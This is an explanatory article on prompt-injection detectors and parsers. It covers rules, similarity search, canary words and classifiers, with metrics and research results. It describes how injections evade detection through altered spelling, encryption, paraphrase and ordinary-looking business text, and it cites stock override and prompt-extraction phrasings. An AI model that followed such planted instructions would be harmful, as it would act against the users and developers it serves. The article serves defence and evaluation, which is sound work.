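# Prompt-injection detectors and downstream parsers: how crafted text defeats them, and how far to rely on detection

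## How hostile text reaches a model and the software behind it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Developers build products on a language model by giving it instructions in ordinary language, such as "summarise this email", along with the material to work on. If that material contains instructions of its own, the model may follow them too. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in other content the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

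The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. A Twitter user tried it out that May, and the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed it independently in September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was responding to examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation and printed a phrase planted in the source text. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form. The paper showed that an attacker needs no access to the victim's chatbot and can instead leave text where the system will fetch it, such as in an email.

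The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications. That was the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. As the headline indicates, the ranking is based more on practitioners' worry than on a long record of incidents.

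### Why a prompt has no enforced boundary

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. SQL is a language programs use to retrieve records from a database. If a program inserts a user's input directly into an SQL command, even the name O'Brien can cause trouble, because an apostrophe also closes quoted text in SQL. The database then reads the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker exploits this flaw by deliberately entering text that the database will read as part of the command.

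The fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name separately. The database then looks for a customer whose name matches the whole string, punctuation included. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database using this style of query will "always distinguish between code and data", whatever the visitor types.

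Prompts have no counterpart to this, because the developer's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), all of which it uses to predict the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the SQL comparison can mislead for this reason. SQL injection has a proper fix, but prompt injection may never get one, so the article advises designers to plan to limit the damage. In 2022, Willison had hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had updated the same post to say this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

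Chat systems use special markers to label text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give each source a different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how the model represents text internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels and 83% with no labels. They still scored 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, which shows that style far outweighed the label.

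That evidence comes from one conversation with one small open model. But the same team also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where they showed the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make the point mathematically. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal statistician inspects one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the statistician can reach is

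P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With TV at 0.9, the best possible guess is still wrong one time in twenty.

The strength of this result depends on the overlap. For raw embeddings, the overlap follows directly because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in position and context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee under stated conditions, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It also does not cover designs in which something other than the model authorises actions.

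Researchers have tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Attack success fell on both direct and indirect benchmarks, and the models stayed as useful as before. However, the work covers only single exchanges in which the roles of instruction and data are clear from the start. It also only lowers the attack success rate, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that data is not parsed as part of the command.

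### An email assistant, stage by stage

Dana asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One, from a caterer, contains Thursday's lunch menu and a sentence asking any assistant that reads it to reply that Dana will attend. At worst, the caterer makes one lunch too many, but a harmful message would reach the assistant the same way.

The mail service turns the caterer's text into a record with fields. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that the mail service fills in the sender and message ID of such a record, but the outsider decides every character of the subject and body. Search code then picks the records that bear on Dana's request. The outsider has some influence over this step too. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant,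 and some entrants worded their subject lines so that the search would pick their emails.

The message then goes to the detector, which is any component that labels text or an action as a likely prompt injection. The detector takes in the text the caterer wrote, often with no other context, and outputs a label or a score. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold and either passes the message on or holds it back. The developer chooses both the detector and the threshold. Some systems also place a detector after the model to examine the proposed action.

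The model receives the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the caterer's message, and returns text. It is hardest to tell who is in control at this stage, because three parties wrote the input and nothing enforces the distinction between their parts.

The model returns only a string of characters. The developer has specified its format, which might be a summary with links in lightweight markup, or an object with named fields when the assistant needs to use a tool. The caterer may still control part of the string, because summaries include quotes from their sources.

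A downstream parser converts that string into something another program displays, stores or executes, such as a heading, a clickable link, or a call to the reply tool with a recipient and a text. The developer wrote the parser, but the brackets and quotation marks in the string determine where a field begins and ends, and some of those characters may have come from the caterer.

At the last stage, a browser shows the page, or the mail service sends the reply, using Dana's permissions. The caterer has no access to her account and doesn't need it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the danger as a combination of a source, through which an outsider can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the message is the source and the reply tool is the sink, and the caterer gets an answer only if both are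 present.

### A missed attack and a misled parser

A detector can fail to flag hostile text. Separately, a parser can treat output that an outsider influenced as structure the developer intended. OWASP's 2026 list also has separate entries for prompt injection and improper output handling, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Suppose the caterer's sentence gets past the detector and the summary falsely states that Dana has already accepted. The detector has failed and Dana is misinformed, even though the parser correctly displays the summary as plain text.

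A message that the detectors miss may also have no effect. In the first phase of the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, entrants made about 371,000 submissions, and roughly 180,000 reached the model without a flag. Only 7,200 of those led to a call to the email tool, and about 3,000 to a call with the right recipient and content. The organisers also recorded how the model responded to the 183,000 flagged messages, and 34,000 of them triggered the tool. That is about 19%, against 4% of the unflagged messages, so wording that evaded the detectors was, on the whole, worse at steering the model.

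Detectors miss some hostile text because it doesn't look like an instruction. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One version claims an authority the user never gave, such as a company policy that already permits the assistant to send acknowledgements. The other makes a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta trained these classifiers to spot a cruder kind of attack, but a better classifier would face the same difficulty if it saw only the email, because it couldn't check whether the company really has such a policy. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie without the necessary context.

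The parser can fail even when there is no attack. Suppose a colleague sends Dana a note on how to write links for the company website, with an example. The assistant quotes the example in its summary, and the display code turns the quotation into a live link. The note contained nothing for a detector to find, yet text from outside has become part of the page's structure. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a more damaging case, in which a user asks a chat feature for a database query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the application runs it unchecked. Tuning a detector does not help in cases like these, where nothing is hidden.

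The worst incidents require both the detector and the software handling the model's output to fail. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw in which a crafted email passed Microsoft's injection classifier, and weaknesses in the handling of links and images in Copilot's output could then let private data leak.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Studies of detectors report several rates, which are easier to tell apart with invented numbers. Suppose Dana's company receives 10,000 messages in a month and 100 of them are attacks.

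| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even at 2%, more than two-thirds of the 288 flagged messages are false alarms, because harmless messages far outnumber attacks. Lowering the detector's threshold generally raises both rates, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

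Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the goal a study defines, and studies define different goals. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks evade the detector, and 4 of those 10 make the assistant send an unwanted reply. The attack success rate is 10% if the goal is to evade the detector and 4% if the goal is to cause the unwanted reply.

A study's success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or attackers. Fewer than 1% of the first-phase submissions in *LLMail-Inject* succeeded end to end. But in one of its harder settings, with every defence switched on at once, about one in six of the teams that tried eventually got through. The second number matters more to a company facing an attacker who can send unlimited emails.

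A static test runs a defence against a fixed set of attacks that were written without that defence in mind. It is easy to run and repeat, but a good score may mean only that the defence stops attacks already in circulation.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence, tries an attack against it, and revises the attack based on the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

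## Keyword rules and similarity search

The simplest detectors compare new text with a record of past attacks. Some use a deny-list of words, phrases or patterns to block. Others search a database of whole attacks for text with a similar meaning. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both approaches in open-source tools. The deny-lists caught at most a third of the attacks. Similarity search caught far more, but it did worse on attacks disguised in ways its database didn't include.

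### Matching words and phrases

A developer can try to block a stock attack phrase by searching each message for that exact string. An extra word within the phrase defeats the search, so most tools use regular expressions, which can match many variations of a phrase. A pattern might require a verb meaning "disregard", then a word such as "earlier", then "instructions", with room for a few other words in between. The detector checks the message against every pattern and usually flags it if any one matches. The caterer's message to Dana would pass, because a request for an assistant to confirm her attendance matches no part of that pattern.

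The open-source scanner Vigil uses patterns in YARA, a format that malware analysts also use, according to its project page, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*. Other systems add up weaker evidence. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, whose rule engine has 93 patterns in seven categories. A further 50 terms contribute to a risk score from 0 to 100. The engine flags a text if the score exceeds 50 or if the text's mix of words looks like an attempt to take control.

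Rebuff, another open-source tool, filters incoming text with what its developers call heuristics. According to Gakh and Bahsi, this step compares the text with stored strings, most of them words typical of one familiar attack, and computes a match score. Rebuff flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, 0.75 by default.

### Measuring closeness to known attacks

Similarity search is meant to catch reworded attacks. An embedding model converts a whole text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding and often several hundred numbers long, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the steps. The developer collects known attacks from public repositories and security exercises, embeds each one, and stores the embeddings in a database. When a message arrives, the same model embeds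 it, and the detector compares its embedding with the stored ones.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For a message x and a stored attack a, each a list of n numbers, it is

cos(x, a) = (x₁a₁ + … + xₙaₙ) / (√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) × √(a₁² + … + aₙ²))

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so the result depends only on the angle between them. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction (*Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers*, 2026). For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) doubles its length but leaves the similarity at 0.96.

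The detector then applies a threshold, τ, to the closest match:

flag x if the largest cos(x, a) in the database is at least τ

Some tools use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, and flag anything below a limit. In a sample result on Vigil's page, the distance between a stock attack phrase and its own stored copy is almost zero, and four close variants are between 0.03 and 0.07 away. Gakh and Bahsi settled on a limit of about 0.17 for Vigil, which allows for looser rewording.

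Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) measured this tradeoff in a related design that links users' queries when they are similar enough. Thresholds of 90–95% failed to link related attacks, thresholds of 60–70% let in noise, and 80% worked best on that data.

### Planting a canary word

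A canary word is a random string that the developer adds to the model's instructions. An ordinary answer wouldn't include it, so if the string appears in the output, the model has probably revealed its instructions. Ordinary code can check for it before anyone sees the answer. Vigil also has a mode in which the developer instructs the model to include the canary word in every answer, so its absence suggests that something has diverted the model.

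When a canary word leaks, Rebuff can store the embedding of the prompt that caused the leak, so that its similarity search can catch similar prompts later. By the time the word leaks, the first such attack has already worked on the model, although the application can still withhold the answer. A leak check would also do nothing about the caterer's message, which was written to get a reply to the caterer, not to extract the developer's instructions.

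### A test on 11,000 prompt leaks

Gakh and Bahsi used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to build an assistant that answers questions about stored documents. They attacked it with prompt leaks, a kind of direct prompt injection that makes a model reveal its developer's instructions. They created 11 classes of attack by starting from plain requests and adding up to four techniques, such as telling the model to disregard what came before or replacing letters with look-alike symbols. They collected 1,000 samples for each class, all of which reliably leaked the instructions, and added 1,000 harmless requests.

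They ran these samples through Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard, which contributed only a trained classifier. All three were early versions. Rebuff's developers describe it as a prototype that cannot give complete protection. Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, presents it in Help Net Security's *Vigil* as more a demonstration of what is possible than a tool to use directly in production.

Unlike real traffic, this test set contains far more attacks than harmless messages, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.956 on F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks). Gakh and Bahsi therefore tuned the similarity thresholds with a measure that gives precision much more weight. But they tuned them on the same samples they used to report results, so the similarity figures are close to a best case. Both similarity scanners raised many false alarms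 at the default thresholds.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules (Vigil) | 24.8% | 0% |
| Substring matching (Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity search (Vigil) | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Similarity search (Rebuff) | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Similarity search with added examples (Rebuff) | 93% | 0.6% |
| Canary word, as supplied (Vigil) | 0% | not reported |
| Canary word, as supplied (Rebuff) | under 1% | not reported |
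| Canary word with added instructions (Rebuff) | about 72% | not reported |

The trained classifiers in the same study caught over 96% of the attacks, and a model judge running on GPT-4o caught 87%.

Gakh and Bahsi expected the pattern rules to detect little. Only three of the 11 classes contain an undisguised version of the stock phrase about disregarding instructions, so the best plausible recall was 3/11, or 27.3%. Vigil's recall was lower because it missed about 270 of the 3,000 samples in those classes, as some used a verb that its rules did not include.

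Rebuff's list lacked the same verb, but to the researchers' surprise it caught some samples with substituted letters, at scores barely above the threshold. Seven of the 11 classes contain the stock phrase in some form, so Rebuff's recall of 33% means it caught only about half of the samples it could have matched. The other four contain nothing for either tool to match, since someone can ask for a model's first instructions without using any suspicious words. Rebuff was also far slower than Vigil's patterns.

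The similarity databases held the stock phrase and prompts that set up an imaginary scenario. The researchers expected the search to find only classes that contained the stock phrase. It found every plain example in those classes, but Vigil's search also caught 86% of the direct requests without the phrase. Embedding search therefore matches related wording, as *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* claims. It was less effective against disguised spelling, and Vigil's recall fell to 56% when the same direct requests had letters replaced by symbols.

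To fix this, the researchers added disguised examples to Rebuff's database. Recall on direct requests with substituted letters then rose from 72% to 99.7% at one fixed threshold. The added examples used the same kind of disguise as the test samples, so the result shows that a database can cover a disguise once someone has collected examples of it.

Vigil has a second similarity scanner, which compares each prompt with the model's answer. Its premise is that an attack and the answer it produces differ in meaning more than an ordinary question and answer do. Scores for harmless requests were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, so no threshold worked.

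The canary words failed because the model left them out when the attacks made it reveal its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat a random string in front of the instructions as part of them, and that the punctuation around Vigil's string made it look like a programmer's comment. Moving Vigil's word into the middle of the instructions made no difference. Detection improved in Rebuff when a line told the model that the word was a secret, to include only if someone asked for its instructions. Detection then ranged from 41% to 94% across the classes.

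The repaired check works only if the model obeys one of the developer's instructions while an attacker is trying to override them. The researchers also describe a simpler check that searches each answer for passages of the developer's instructions. Both checks miss a leak if the model returns the text in altered form.

### Why a list of attacks stays incomplete

The same instruction can be worded in many ways. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions to AI reviewers in legal contracts. They also wrote five detection patterns based on published attack phrases, and fixed them before running them on any contract. The patterns caught two of the nine attack templates, or 22.2% of the attacks. Several of the templates they missed gave the AI reviewer much the same instruction in the style of an ordinary contract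 clause.

More patterns don't necessarily improve detection. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested 75 handwritten patterns, which caught 14.1% of attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an engine that relied largely on patterns caught 22 of 30 reworded attacks (73%) and wrongly flagged two of 20 harmless documents. The test had only six attacks of each type, and the engine caught all six of some types but only one of another.

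These figures probably depend at least as much on the test attacks as on the rules. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much a test set can inflate a detector's score. Their 93 patterns caught 61% of the attacks in a collection of 5,000 texts. But about two-thirds of the texts were placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrappers around attacks contained suspicious phrases themselves. On the unwrapped texts, with duplicates removed, the patterns caught only 43% of attacks. A rule that recognised only the opening words of the four malicious wrappers would have caught 73% of the attacks in the full collection, with no false alarms.

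A list also grows only after someone notices an attack, reports it, and writes a rule or stores an example. Users must then install the update. Meanwhile, an attacker can adapt with little effort, because Vigil and Rebuff both publish their code and the attacker can test new wording against them in private.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found weak evidence of the same problem in their full pipeline, which combines rules with similarity to a reference set of 565 texts. Among standalone attacks, the pipeline flagged 92% of those already in the reference set and 83% of those that were not. The gap suggests that a test that reuses stored examples can overstate performance on new ones, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

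The third cause is that the text a scanner checks may differ in form from the text the model finally interprets. Language models can read misspellings, translate and decode, while a pattern matches only literal characters. Townsend (August 2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had got hostile instructions past safety checks by keeping them encrypted until a later stage.

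The mismatch can also arise by accident. Heimann and colleagues sampled 120 contracts from each of two collections and found that PDF text extraction had left stray spaces inside words in 90% of one sample and all of the other. A pattern that requires the whole word "instructions" misses it if a space splits it, although a language model will usually still recognize the word.

### What normalising text can repair

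Developers can narrow this last gap by normalising text, converting it to a standard form before matching. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes three steps. The first replaces variants of a character with one standard version. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts, contains many near-duplicates, so two words can look the same on screen and still fail to match. The second reduces runs of spaces to a single space, and the third decodes common encodings such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits.

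Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's engine goes further, with decoders for seven encodings. It runs every pattern on four versions of each text: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters collapsed, and one in lower case. Keeping the original is useful because normalising can damage legitimate text. For example, the engine converts Cyrillic letters to similar Latin ones, which would garble an ordinary message in Russian.

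Normalising works for known changes that code can reverse. It doesn't turn an unlisted verb into a listed one, translate a sentence, or decrypt text without the key. Collapsing runs of spaces doesn't rejoin the split words in the contracts, because each break is a single space that looks like any other. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report 43% recall on distinct standalone texts with all the decoders and all four versions in use, so catching most of what the engine missed would take something other than cleaner text.

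Developers also have to decide whether to pass the model the original text or the normalised copy. If the scanner checks the copy and the model receives the original, they still process different texts.

### What rules do well

Rules are fast enough to run on every text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text and handled more than 1,000 texts a second on a laptop. When their pipeline called a language model on the same machine, a check took about 2.5 seconds. Corll argues that a first layer should be fast, deterministic, easy to inspect and unable to follow instructions in the text it examines. A regular expression meets all of these conditions.

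Rules also make the reason for each decision clear. Vigil returns the name of the rule that matched, and its similarity search returns the stored attacks closest to the message, with their distances. If the filter holds back a message to Dana, her company's administrator can see why and correct the rule.

Keyword rules and similarity search are best suited to catching copied attacks. According to Vigil's page, detecting known techniques at least covers the more common and documented attacks, but users should not make the tool their only defence. Narrow rules can catch known attacks with few false alarms. Heimann and colleagues' five patterns wrongly flagged two of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 public ones, and none of the 11 trained classifiers in the study did better on both recall and false alarms. Of the inputs Corll's patterns flagged, 99.2% were attacks.

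Broader rules lose this advantage. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a set of patterns caught 68.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 12.9% of harmless texts. Even a narrow rule will flag an email from Dana's IT department that quotes an attack phrase to warn staff about it. Corll calls this the problem of use versus mention, which matching words cannot solve.

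The pipeline that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited included a crude keyword check, which blocked text with words such as "password" or "token" in its first 100 characters. It blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The developers had designed the check for the model's output, but the pipeline was running it on the input. Rules are easy to inspect, but someone still has to inspect the ones that are actually running. This pipeline used a different rule module from the one in its documentation, and that module on its own flagged 53% of harmless texts.

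Similarity search can wrongly flag ordinary questions too. On distinct standalone texts, the same pipeline flagged 86% of attacks but also 21% of harmless texts, counting those it referred to a person. It wrongly flagged questions about repairing a cracked pipe and explaining the greenhouse effect. The false alarms' scores were so close to each other and to those of real attacks that no change of threshold could have removed them without missing a similar number of additional attacks. Gakh and Bahsi got false-positive rates of 1% or less with thresholds tuned to 1,000 requests to a single application, so a company with more varied traffic should not count on matching those rates.

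Gakh and Bahsi recommend flagging a prompt if either the pattern rules or a well-tuned similarity search finds a match, or if a trained classifier and a model judge both flag it. They tested a version of this policy that also let the repaired canary check flag a prompt alone. On the data they had used for tuning, it caught 98.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless requests.

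## Trained classifiers under static and adaptive tests

A trained classifier learns from labelled texts which features go with attacks, so it can flag wording that no rule or stored example covers. The trained classifiers caught more of the prompt leaks that Gakh and Bahsi collected than any rule or similarity search did, but they also raised more false alarms. Nobody had written those leaks with a particular classifier in mind.

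### From tokens to a decision

Developers make most of these classifiers by fine-tuning, or further training, a compact general-purpose text model on texts labelled "attack" or "harmless". Protect AI, a security company, fine-tuned a model called DeBERTa to make the classifier used in both LLM Guard and Vigil. Nasr and colleagues describe the same method for Meta's Prompt Guard and a research detector called PIGuard.

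When the caterer's message reaches such a classifier, the classifier splits it into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one. Successive layers then adjust every embedding in light of the tokens around it, so that "reply" in an order to an assistant ends up with different numbers from "reply" in "I look forward to your reply". The last of these layers condenses the message into one list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The classifier multiplies each by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results, plus a constant:

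z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The sum z can be any number, so a final step squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a score p of 0.5, and a sum of 4 gives about 0.98. The tool flags the message if p is at least the threshold τ.

During training, each attack adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the classifier's score, and each harmless text adds −ln(1 − p). An attack that scores 0.98 adds 0.02 to the total, while one that scores 0.02 adds 3.9. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the total. It does not define what an instruction is or who may give one. Any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless texts will lower the penalty, even if it is unrelated to hostile intent.

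Classifiers of this size can process only a limited amount of text at once, so developers have to decide how to handle long documents. BrowseSafe-Guard, a web page detector from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *BrowseSafe++* (2026), splits each page into overlapping 512-token windows and gives the page the score of its most suspicious window. LLM Guard can score a message as a whole or sentence by sentence.

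### Setting the threshold

Gakh and Bahsi ran the same Protect AI classifier in both tools, which makes the effect of the settings unusually easy to see.

| Tool and setting | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, sentence by sentence | 0.92 | 100% | 15.7% |
| LLM Guard, full mode | 0.92 | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil | 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Vigil, stricter threshold | 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% |

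In full mode, LLM Guard missed about 11 of the 11,000 attacks and wrongly flagged 127 of the 1,000 harmless requests. Vigil with a threshold of 0.98 missed about 154 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 requests. At 0.999, it missed about 352 and wrongly flagged 14. The two Vigil configurations differ only in threshold, but LLM Guard and Vigil may also prepare the text differently.

Because the formula for p squeezes large values of z together near 1, moving a threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 raises it from 3.9 to 6.9 in terms of z. Developers who choose a round number such as 0.9 or 0.95 can therefore end up far from the setting they need. LLM Guard fixes its threshold in its code and returns only 0 or 1, so a company with too many false alarms can't adjust it. Gakh and Bahsi recommend LLM Guard where a missed attack is the worst outcome, but they consider Vigil at 0.98 the more practical choice in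 general.

Many companies could not tolerate a false-positive rate of 5% or even 1.4%. *PromptShield* (2025) measured detectors at a rate of 0.1%, or one harmless text in a thousand. Its own classifier caught 65% of attacks at that rate, and the best earlier detector caught 9%. The comparison favours PromptShield, because its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test. Even so, the 9% result is a reason to be wary of other detectors, because one with a respectable overall score can be nearly useless at the false-positive rate a busy mail system requires.

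Many overall scores hide this because they ignore the threshold. A common one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It measures how well a detector ranks texts across all thresholds. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the models that ranked texts best did not always catch the most attacks at a low false-positive rate.

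A detector's threshold can also become unsuitable when the underlying model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes that read a language model's internal activations, and kept their thresholds fixed while the model changed. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the problem, because the update shifted the scores but left their order almost intact. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main comparisons. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, without new labelled attacks, brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine cases in the first phase of the study.

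A text classifier that runs separately from the assistant's model does not have this fault, but retraining the classifier can also change its scores, so its developer should recheck the threshold after every update.

### Comparisons that hide the threshold

Published comparisons often give a buyer too little information. In *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*, Constellation Network complains that two developers can both advertise an F1 of 95% while tuning the threshold separately for each dataset, keeping it secret, or testing on data that overlaps with their training data. Constellation Network sells a detector and benefits if its rivals' numbers look bad, but the complaint is fair. A company that installs a detector has to choose a threshold before it sees next month's mail, so a test that picks the best threshold for each dataset afterwards gives the detector an advantage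 it won't have in use.

Moving the detection threshold can improve results substantially. In *GuardNet* (2026), it raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 with no change to the underlying classifiers. The paper warns against tuning on the final test set, because this makes the results too optimistic.

Constellation Network used held-out data to set one threshold for its detector, with false positives capped at 1%, and applied it to every dataset. When comparing its detector with a competitor's, it reset the threshold to match the competitor's published false-positive rate. Matching false-positive rates is the right way to compare recall, although a vendor's choice of datasets can still make its product look better.

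### Why classifiers miss attacks

A classifier can learn to rely on incidental features of its training examples. If the attacks in a training set come from hacking forums and the harmless texts from customer service, the topic alone separates most of them. Stock attack phrases are another easy cue. The classifier then does well on any test with the same features, but it will miss an attack that lacks them or flag a harmless text that has them.

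Chen and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by training on pairs of web pages. Each pair contains one page with an injection and the same page without it, so topic and layout can't give the answer away. They also added a term to the training penalty for each pair:

λ ln(1 + e^(m − z₊ + z₋))

Here z₊ is the sum for the attacked page and z₋ is the sum for its clean twin. The term shrinks towards zero as z₊ exceeds z₋ by more than the margin m, and λ sets the term's weight relative to the ordinary penalty. A feature that both pages share adds nothing to z₊ − z₋, so it can't reduce the term.

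The classifier and the language model may also process the same characters differently. Hackett, Birch and colleagues point out that developers can train the two on entirely different data (*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, 2025). A large model can still interpret some misspelt or encoded text that a small classifier may process only as unfamiliar fragments, without the features it learned to associate with attacks. The classifier may also accept less text or support fewer tokens than the model it protects. The same mismatch limits pattern matching, but a classifier has no rule file that people can inspect to find which characters cause trouble.

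Other attacks are readable and look like ordinary business text. Nasr and colleagues found that many texts that beat detectors were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intent to override the user. Some resembled routine notes about office procedure. As with the pairs of business emails, a classifier that sees only the note can't check whether it is genuine. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks would also flag real notes. The problem is even harder on web pages, which are full of legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text.

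More training data should help with the shortcuts and the unfamiliar characters. It can do much less about instructions that look ordinary.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

The Protect AI classifier's measured recall varies widely between tests. At Vigil's threshold of 0.98, it caught 98.6% of the prompt leaks. Hackett and colleagues measured 84% on unaltered attacks from a different public collection. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), it missed 15 of 30 indirect injections in a category about scams and fraud. In the same test, a newer version of Prompt Guard at a fixed threshold missed 10% of one category and 83% of another. Thirty items is a small sample, but the gap between 10% and 83% is too wide to be noise. A single recall figure depends as much on the mix of attacks in the test as on the detector.

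Repetition makes the problem worse. If forty attacks in a test are near copies of each other, a detector that catches one will probably catch them all, so the forty hits are little more evidence than one. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 entries in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to another entry. AdvBench doesn't test prompt injection, so the figure doesn't apply directly. But injection collections also share entries and include attacks generated from templates, so they may contain many near copies too.

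Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public collections of prompt injections and removed exact duplicates, leaving 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They sorted thousands of these by how each was constructed to mislead the model. Attacks usually combined several techniques drawn from only a few underlying mechanisms, and common agent benchmarks left parts of the range untested. Entrants in the LLMail-Inject contest, who could adjust their emails after each failure, favoured mechanisms that those benchmarks undersample. A detector can therefore pass a popular benchmark without being tested on the kind of attack a persistent attacker would settle on.

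The harmless prompts in a test need as much scrutiny as the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, took its harmless prompts from public collections and templates, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the collected ones before release. *PIDS-Bench* acknowledges that its false-positive rates therefore describe how a detector behaves on paraphrased text. Dana's colleagues send half-finished sentences and forwarded threads, so a detector's false-positive rate on their mail might be higher or lower.

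### Real injections in four page views

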